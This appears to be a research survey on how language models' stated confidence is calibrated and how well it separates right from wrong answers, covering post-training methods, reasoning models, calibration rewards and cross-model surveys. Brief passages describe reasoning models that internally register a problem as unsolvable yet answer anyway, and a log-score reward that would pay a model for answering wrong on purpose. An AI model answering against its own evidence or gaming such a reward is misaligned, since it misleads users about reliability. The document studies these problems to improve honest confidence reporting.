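Comparing released models before and after post-training can't isolate the effect of the training method, because developers change the data and the method together. Xie, Liu and Yao trained one model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, in three ways on the same data. The seven tasks included classification, grade-school maths and trivia. To measure confidence in classification, they used the probabilities of the labels. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

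| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After imitation | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE compared with the starting model, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper's abstract describes both methods as degrading the reliability of confidence. The fall in AUROC came entirely from the grade-school maths problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average over the other six tasks was 0.81 both before and after DPO. The model got about 94% of the maths problems right, so the drop depends on relatively few mistakes.

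The experiment also started from Qwen3 4B Instruct rather than a base model. That model had already gone through reinforcement learning, including for reasoning, so GRPO may have sharpened it little further. The experiment is better evidence that further training by imitation can improve both calibration and error discrimination in an already sharpened model. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so some of the gain came from practice at the test task.

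Xie, Liu and Yao also show that sharpening makes a confidence threshold less useful. Their system looked up documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. For the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those values. After imitation, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. The starting model's confidence still discriminated fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.829 on these questions, so an operator could have checked a fixed share of answers, those with the lowest confidence, instead of setting a threshold.

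### The limits of calibration by further training

Xiao and colleagues try to work out when further training can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. They define $a^*$ as the highest accuracy that a model with an ECE of exactly 0 could reach with current architectures and training methods, and $a$ as the accuracy of the model in question.

If $a$ is no higher than $a^*$, the model is in the *calibratable regime*, where it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A reasonably well-trained model in this regime should have an ECE between 0 and $2(a^* - a)$. If $a$ is higher than $a^*$, the model is in the *non-calibratable regime*, where ECE must be above 0 and can be as high as $2(a - a^*)$. For instance, if $a^*$ is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could have an ECE from 0 to 0.20, while the ECE of a model with 70% accuracy would have to be above 0.

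The impossibility in the second case follows from the definition of $a^*$, since a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy would make $a^*$ at least 70%. Nobody knows how to calculate $a^*$ for a real model, and Xiao and colleagues leave this as an open problem. So a developer can't use the framework to predict whether calibration will reduce accuracy.

It also applies only to probabilities taken directly from the trained model. Remapping confidence with enough labelled questions can still bring ECE close to 0 in the non-calibratable regime.

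Xiao and colleagues experimented on four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen because they were badly calibrated. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B assistant because its calibration was decent in their tests, although Kong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.253 for it on MMLU-Redux. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the answer letter. They then tested each model on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

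| Method | Average ECE, same sources | Average ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.174 | 0.118 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.045 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on questions from the same sources and left scores about the same on tests of how much people or other models like the responses. This supports the claim that preference-trained models are usually in the calibratable regime. Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling suggests that uniform sharpening was not the only problem with these models.

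Xiao and colleagues then trained the models on the text of the questions as well. In three of the four models, accuracy on the same sources rose much further, to 83–85%, but ECE was 0.09–0.10 even with a penalty for miscalibration. They interpret this as a move into the non-calibratable regime. However, these models did no better overall on ARC-Challenge than those trained only on answers, so overfitting to one kind of question is another plausible explanation. When they trained a model on the calibration penalty alone, it drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near 0 and 25% accuracy.

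## Reasoning, and training models to report accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has taught many recent models to reason at length before answering, trying alternatives, checking their work and backtracking. This reasoning could make confidence more informative, because it gives the model more evidence about whether it has solved the problem. But the usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. Adding a score for how accurate the stated confidence is fixes much of the calibration problem. Its effect on error discrimination is less consistent, especially on topics outside the training data.

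### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary post-trained models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA for one pair per family:

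| Family | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 71.5% | 68.7% | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1% | 76.8% | 0.207 | 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.807 |

ECE fell in every pair. AUROC rose by 0.10 or more in two pairs and by about 0.01 in the other two, and those smaller rises could easily be chance. Qwen3 should give the cleanest comparison because it is one model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. However, the published figures for its reasoning mode match those for a separate model, QwQ, in every column, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

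Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On a second set of factual questions, the GLM reasoning model was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%) but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The gains in discrimination were smaller on hard multiple-choice questions. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, reasoning improved the Qwen2.5 pair's Brier score from 0.416 to 0.305 but raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.537. In three comparisons the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one. They call this an unearned advantage. The difference in confidence still helps a reviewer identify wrong answers,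 but it disappears when there is no list of options.

They also cut chains of reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as the chain went on, while the ordinary models showed no significant trend. Removing the exploration and backtracking from the chains made calibration worse. Telling models to think explicitly about their confidence helped only a little. Ordinary models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to explore and backtrack. This is good evidence that reasoning itself, and not just the extra training, makes stated confidence more accurate in models of this size.

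*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were usually overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Adding a round of introspection improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some of the findings that seem to disagree are compatible, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still be overconfident. The best of Yoon and colleagues' models still had an ECE of about 0.2 on the second set of factual questions. The results on longer reasoning do conflict, but they come from different models and benchmarks, so it is unclear whether more reasoning helps in general or only up to a point.

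### Abstention and repeated answers

Reasoning training seems to make models worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, missing information or a false premise. Reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where developers had trained the models to reason. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining.

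This doesn't contradict the findings on stated confidence, since a model can have low confidence and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. A reward that gives nothing for abstaining and something for a lucky guess should produce this behaviour. A user who sees only the answer doesn't benefit from any internal estimate the model has of its chances of being right.

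Sampling-based confidence also behaves differently in reasoning models. In base models, chain of thought made this confidence too low relative to the accuracy of a vote over the sampled answers. Del and colleagues instead measured discrimination, in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they ran gpt-oss-20b with matched token budgets, agreement among answers discriminated much less well at high reasoning effort than at low. This may be partly because a long chain of thought already contains rejected alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement between attempts. A fixed budget also allows fewer attempts when each one is longer.

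| Subject | Stated, 1 attempt | Stated, 8 attempts | Agreement, 8 attempts | Both signals, 2 attempts | Both signals, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and others | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The table gives AUROC. Combining the two signals over two attempts gave a higher AUROC than either signal alone over eight, so the signals carry partly different information. Discrimination was best in maths, the main subject of reasoning training, and worst in law, where a single stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.574. The maths averages are less reliable than they appear, because one of the three tasks has only 60 problems.

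### Confidence before and after an attempt

Confidence before an attempt is a forecast of whether the model will solve the problem. Afterwards, it is a judgment of one particular answer. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models for both on 100 problems involving text, code and images. The first request forbade any calculation, since a reasoning model may otherwise solve the problem before giving its forecast. Seven of the models had these results:

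| Model | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.584 | 0.481 |

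Five of the seven models discriminated better after the attempt. Trinity was an exception, but its result means little because it solved only 4% of the problems, so its AUROC depends on about four right answers. Calibration, measured by ECE, was worse after the attempt in five of all nine models, including four whose discrimination had improved. Working through a problem seems to give these models better evidence about which answers are right, while often leaving their confidence further from their accuracy.

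Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the study's standards at both points, with an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15. With 100 problems per model, small differences in the table are not reliable.

Cao, Qin and colleagues compared the length of nine models' reasoning on problems where the models had low, medium and high confidence. None of the models consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low, though doing so would be sensible. Claude models often wrote less when they were confident, while several open models wrote more.

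They then built an external controller for Sonnet 4.6. A small classifier uses the two confidence values to either accept the answer or trigger another attempt. After several attempts, the model chooses among them without seeing the confidence values. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and choosing among them reached 53.7% at nearly twice the cost.

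Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where the first answer had low confidence and from 36% to 55% where it had medium confidence. On high-confidence problems, it fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. A third of the first answers to those problems were wrong, so the controller left many confident errors uncorrected. It is also uncertain how much the confidence values contributed to the gains. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the controller reached 47.0% accuracy, while assigning the same number of retries at random reached 45.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

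Confidence was also a poor guide to which of several attempts at a problem was best. Its typical standard deviation was 0.048 between attempts at the same problem, compared with 0.270 between problems. Much of the discrimination in the table above could therefore come from recognising hard problems, and less from recognising faulty answers.

### A reward that makes honesty the best policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Any stated confidence is as good as any other. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

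$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, given what the model can work out. The expected Brier penalty is $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same algebra as in the decomposition of the Brier score, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (p-q)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

For any given answer, the best choice is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, giving the first with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, giving it with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and giving the second with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

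The bonus for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could write an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reported at 60% confidence, would receive an average penalty of 0.24.

Damani and colleagues show that the argument works for bounded scores like the Brier score. It fails for the logarithmic score, another common way to score forecasts, because that penalty can grow without limit. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, an honest 60% answer would receive about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0. A model would therefore get more reward by answering wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger bonus for correct answers would shrink this range but never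 remove it.

This reward also favors better discrimination. For example, if two calibrated models are both 70% accurate, one that always reports 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.49 per question, while one that reports 100% on half the questions and 40% on the rest averages 0.58. Training therefore rewards a model for finding any signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that such a signal exists or that the model will find it.

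### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Model and signal | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
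|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's ECE on HotpotQA equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, as expected if it was certain of every answer. Its ECE was still better than the base model's, but only because accuracy had risen. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed, so the overconfidence made ECE worse.

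RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Its gain in discrimination there is less clear, because the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence. The information was therefore already available and only needed rescaling. RLCR's advantage is clearer on the six other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no alternative exceeded 0.60, although its ECE was still poor at 0.21.

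A second experiment used maths for training. After ordinary training, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance, and an ECE of 0.26. The confidence reward lowered ECE to 0.10. A variant that first imitated another model's written analyses of uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell considerably.

### CALIBER and the difference between 7B and 30B

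With RLCR, the model states its confidence once, at the end. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, with a different target each time. During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. The target for the first confidence is the share of those attempts that succeed, because before reasoning the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem. The target for the second is whether the answer from that attempt is correct. The reward adds a Brier term for each confidence to the usual bonus for correctness.

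They trained a 7-billion and a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with numerical answers and compared several reward schemes. The results on new maths problems use the confidence after reasoning, except in the scheme that asks for it only before:

| Training | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
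| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Ordinary training again reduced stated confidence to near chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, at both model sizes. CALIBER was clearly better than RLCR for the 7B model. For the 30B model the two were nearly equal, with RLCR slightly ahead on AUROC and Brier score (0.110 against 0.115). The researchers chose the best version of each model using the same problems they used for these results, so all the figures somewhat overstate performance.

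The 30B model that gave its confidence only before reasoning was much like Model A in the earlier example. Its ECE of 0.023 was among the best in the study, but its confidence was almost constant.

Tests on other subjects are more informative about what a model has learned. GPQA consists of very hard science questions. Each cell gives the starting model's result and then CALIBER's:

| Test | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
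|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.419 to 0.093 | 0.584 to 0.585 | 0.248 to 0.025 | 0.626 to 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 to 0.082 | 0.763 to 0.809 | 0.298 to 0.111 | 0.597 to 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 to 0.296 | 0.592 to 0.669 | 0.887 to 0.399 | 0.583 to 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere. On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE fell by more than three quarters, but its discrimination didn't change. The 30B model gained more discrimination than the 7B model on all three tests. This is only weak evidence that larger models can learn more from this kind of training, because the two models also have different architectures. Both remained very overconfident on SimpleQA, where the 30B model got about 5% of questions right but stated an average confidence of around 45%.

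The 30B model's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers much better after reasoning than before. On GPQA, its average confidence before reasoning was 89.0% on attempts that succeeded and 88.8% on those that failed. After reasoning, the averages were 64.8% and 50.4%. On the maths problems, the gap between right and wrong answers grew from 2 points to 22. The 7B model's confidence before reasoning was more informative on maths than the 30B model's, with a gap of 16 points that grew to 29 after reasoning.

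This probably reflects a difficulty in training more than a limit on what larger models know. All 32 attempts at a problem share one target for the first confidence, so the reward for it varies little between attempts and has little effect on what the model learns. To counter this, Finlay and colleagues first trained this confidence alone, for 400 steps in the 7B model but only 100 in the 30B one. They suggest that the first confidence helps calibration on new subjects by capturing how solvable a question is. This is hard to reconcile with the 30B model's results, where the first confidence is almost the same for questions the model solves and those it fails.

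The results of swapping the two targets are more direct evidence for the original choice. The swap raised ECE on all three outside tests at both model sizes, by as much as 0.23. Its effects on AUROC in those tests were small and mixed, so matching the targets mainly helped calibration. The swapped 30B model also seems to have followed the 7B training schedule, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

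One published example shows how attempting a problem can provide new evidence. In the problem, 196 people have caught flu after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each person infected per round. The 7B model started with 80% confidence. It wrote down the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, guessed 14 (the answer is 13) and lowered its confidence to 30%. A wrong equation with a whole-number solution would not have given it this warning.

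### Training on the model's own judgments

The methods above need right answers for training. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, do without them. They adjust a model's stated confidence towards its P(True), which they normalise by comparing the model's answer with alternative answers. On 2,000 questions from four datasets, this reduced ECE in all four models they tested but reduced AUROC in three:

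| Model | ECE, before training | ECE, after | AUROC, before training | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

The normalised P(True) itself had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.72 in these models. Training therefore transferred the general level of P(True) to the stated confidence but lost much of its ability to rank individual answers. An operator who wanted to find errors would do better to use P(True) directly, though this takes more compute per question.

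Hedna and colleagues also tried agreement among ten samples as the training target for Llama 3.2 3B. ECE rose to 0.432, more than twice that of the untrained model. The model often repeated the same wrong answer across samples, and training taught it to state high confidence in those answers. A model's stated confidence can also end up tracking agreement among its samples when the training target is accuracy.

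### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the predictions depended on. The models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, had between 3 billion and about 14 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. They gave their confidence before answering, so it had to reflect their knowledge of the answer rather than their ability to check one.

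The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MedMCQA (medical exams) and a set of generated arithmetic problems. Two of these had both a 4-option and a 10-option version, which made five datasets. Training and test questions came from different topics. For example, the MedMCQA test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin, which were left out of training.

The study defines accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour. With $H$ for the entropy of the probabilities over $M$ options,

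$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. These examples have four options:

| Probability on the right option | Probabilities on the three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
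| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The models in the first and last rows are equally consistent, but one is almost always right and the other almost always wrong.

For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter and a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the network's internal activations into one number. Training minimised the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy on each question. The adapted copy could no longer answer questions; it only predicted the original's accuracy.

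Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test topics (0.04 on average). After training, confidence read from the models' internal activations by a probe had a correlation of 0.73, and confidence improved in every model on every dataset. Because only the second figure uses a probe, some of the gain may come from reading the activations directly, and the study doesn't separate this from the effect of training.

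The average also doesn't show where the predictions fail. On the MedMCQA test topics, a plot of Qwen3.5-9B's confidence against its accuracy formed a U. Confidence was high for questions the model nearly always got right and lower for those it got right some of the time. It rose again for many questions with accuracy close to zero, where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although accuracy often did.

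The same confidence values correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was trained to predict accuracy, but on unfamiliar topics it predicted something closer to consistency.

If confidence depends on consistency, it should follow a U-shaped curve as accuracy falls. In the table above, as accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.01, consistency drops from 0.88 to 0 and then returns to 0.88. Confidence would stay low at low accuracy only if the model could detect that its consistent answer is wrong, in which case it would usually have had a reason to choose another. Yax and colleagues argue that a model trained on text containing errors can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, with the same internal signal in both cases.

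Training to minimise squared error can't remove the problem if the model has no other evidence. Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one option for a group of questions, and that option is right for 80% of them. The best single prediction for the group is the average accuracy of the model's answers, about 78%, and the wrong answers get this confidence too. If a better model's favoured option were right for 95% of such questions, the best prediction would be about 92%, including for the wrong answers. Such confidence would be well calibrated and would improve with capability on average, but the remaining consistent errors would become harder to detect.

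On the arithmetic test, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test covered multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. The training data therefore reflected the model's performance on very similar problems.

Yax and colleagues tested this explanation by trying every trained model on all five datasets. They subtracted the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy, so a positive difference means that confidence follows accuracy more closely:

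| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All datasets | −0.13 |

Training on arithmetic didn't teach the models a general ability to recognise errors. On other subjects, their confidence reflected consistency rather than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the closer a question was in meaning to the training data, the more confidence reflected accuracy. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and whether confidence reflected accuracy or consistency was 0.49, so distance explains part of the difference.

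Confidence began to follow consistency early in training, on both training and test topics. With longer training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but kept following consistency on the test topics. The models seem to have learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from a record of their results.

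Leakage of consistency into the probe, which sits at the end of the network next to the answer probabilities, can't explain the main result. When training was repeated with the probe halfway through the network, confidence still followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic nearly vanished.

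A correlation of 0.81 between consistency and accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics would still help a reviewer a lot, since many errors occur on questions where the model's answers vary. But consistency can't flag an error that the model makes every time. A developer who tested only on topics similar to the training data would also overestimate how well the model detects its mistakes.

RLCR and CALIBER could have the same weakness on new subjects, because neither study checked whether its models were less confident in consistent errors than in consistent right answers. However, their models can use written reasoning, which Yax and colleagues excluded and which can expose a contradiction, as in the flu problem.

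Yax and colleagues tested ten models, all in a compressed 4-bit form. The largest, phi-4, has only about 14 billion parameters. Most of the models got only around half of the four-option questions right. A much more capable model might know more that conflicts with a false belief, and so be less consistent or less confident when it is wrong. Or it might hold fewer false beliefs but be just as confident in each.

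## Surveys of many released models: does discrimination rise with accuracy?

Among released models, the more accurate ones usually state confidence that better separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Most of this trend comes from the difference between weak and strong models. Among models that already answer more than 90% of a test correctly, accuracy predicts discrimination poorly, and one survey that used P(True) and token probabilities found that discrimination did not rise with accuracy.

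A survey puts the same questions to models from many developers. It can include the commercial models that most people use, and it shows how far models of similar accuracy differ. It can't isolate the effect of scale, because the models also differ in training data, post-training and whether they reason before answering, and developers often keep model sizes secret. The models also aren't independent data points. Eight models from one developer may all have informative confidence because of a single training decision.

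### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

AUROC depends partly on how good a model is at the task. Servajean and Servajean use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe decisions based on noisy evidence, to explain why. In a test where every question has the same two possible answers, each question gives the model some evidence, a number that tends to be positive if the first answer is right and negative if the second is. The model's answer depends on the sign of this number, and its confidence depends on the number's distance from zero. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence when the first answer is right and the average when the second is, in standard deviations of the noise.

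If confidence uses all of this evidence, d′ determines both accuracy and AUROC:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use all their evidence, so they are equally good at judging their own answers. AUROC still rises from 0.66 to 0.90, because an observer with strong evidence makes mistakes almost only on close calls, where its confidence is low. We should therefore expect AUROC to rise somewhat with accuracy even if models get no better at self-assessment.

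Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to the real d′ is 1 if confidence uses all the available evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, GPT-4.1-nano had to decide whether patients had Alzheimer-type decline or depression. It chose Alzheimer-type decline in about 86% of the cases where that was right and 1% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 3.46. Its meta-d′ was only 1.07, a ratio of 0.31, although its AUROC of 0.876 looked good. The ratio is a rough estimate because the model made only seven mistakes.

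Servajean and Servajean applied the same correction to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-choice tasks. In one, the models had to tell whether a sentence was missing a "the". GPT-5's d′ on this task was more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in the ratio were too uncertain to matter in practice. All ratios in the study were between 0.5 and 1. The correction is imperfect, because recent work disputes whether the ratio is fully independent of ability.

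Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two fixed alternatives, which an open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer. Cacioli explains that if researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does.

His replacement measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

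$$\text{normalised information} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The denominator $H$ is the entropy of correctness, which is highest at 50% accuracy. The numerator $I$ is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. The ratio is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it reveals exactly which answers are right. Suppose a model is 80% accurate overall, with 95% accuracy on the half of its answers where it is more confident and 65% on the other half. Knowing which half an answer belongs to reduces the entropy from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.61, so normalised information is about 0.15.

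This measure works for any kind of question. Unlike meta-d′, it adjusts only for how evenly answers split between right and wrong, not for the quality of the evidence behind them. In Cacioli's own data on four models, it gave the same ranking as AUROC.

### Thirty-three models on one test

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models from six developers on the same 1,500 multiple-choice MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. The prompt asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, but not for reasoning. Sixteen models have fewer than 1,500 usable answers, twelve because of timeouts and four because Cacioli excluded replies without a readable answer or confidence value.

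AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which was 38.8% accurate, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 95.1% accurate. These overall values are fairly stable. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half and calculated each model's AUROC on each half, the two sets of AUROCs had a correlation of 0.868.

The Atlas doesn't report a correlation between accuracy and AUROC across models, but its error counts are enough to calculate one. The rank correlation is about 0.77 for all 33 models, about 0.39 for the 18 with accuracy above 90%, and 0.18 for the ten of those 18 that Anthropic didn't make. With so few models, neither of the last two values is clearly different from zero.

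| Family | Models | Accuracy | AUROC, mean | AUROC, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude | 8 | 92–95% | 0.777 | 0.708–0.806 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 87–92% | 0.740 | 0.716–0.769 |
| Zhipu GLM-5 | 1 | 94% | 0.697 | – |
| OpenAI | 5 | 65–90% | 0.695 | 0.582–0.800 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 82–95% | 0.693 | 0.623–0.765 |
| Qwen | 4 | 86–93% | 0.669 | 0.621–0.745 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 39–94% | 0.573 | 0.498–0.771 |

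Models with nearly the same accuracy could differ a lot in error discrimination. GPT-5.4 answered 89.5% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.649. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B was slightly less accurate, at 88.1%, but its AUROC was 0.793. Both made more than 150 mistakes, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably has more to do with how OpenAI trained the two models, or how they responded to this prompt, than with their accuracy.

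The strongest models made too few mistakes to measure small differences in AUROC reliably. Opus 4.6 made 74, so its AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.05 in either direction, a range that includes the scores of six of the other seven Claude models. Even a real rise in AUROC from one generation to the next can come from fixing confident mistakes, without the newer model being any better at giving low confidence to the mistakes that remain.

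The median model made only 20 mistakes per subject group. Opus 4.6 made only eight in the humanities, so its AUROC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied and professional questions and 0.485 on science, but the science figure is based on only seven mistakes. Cacioli warns against interpreting most individual models' profiles across subjects, because a model's pattern of AUROCs on half of the questions barely predicted its pattern on the other half.

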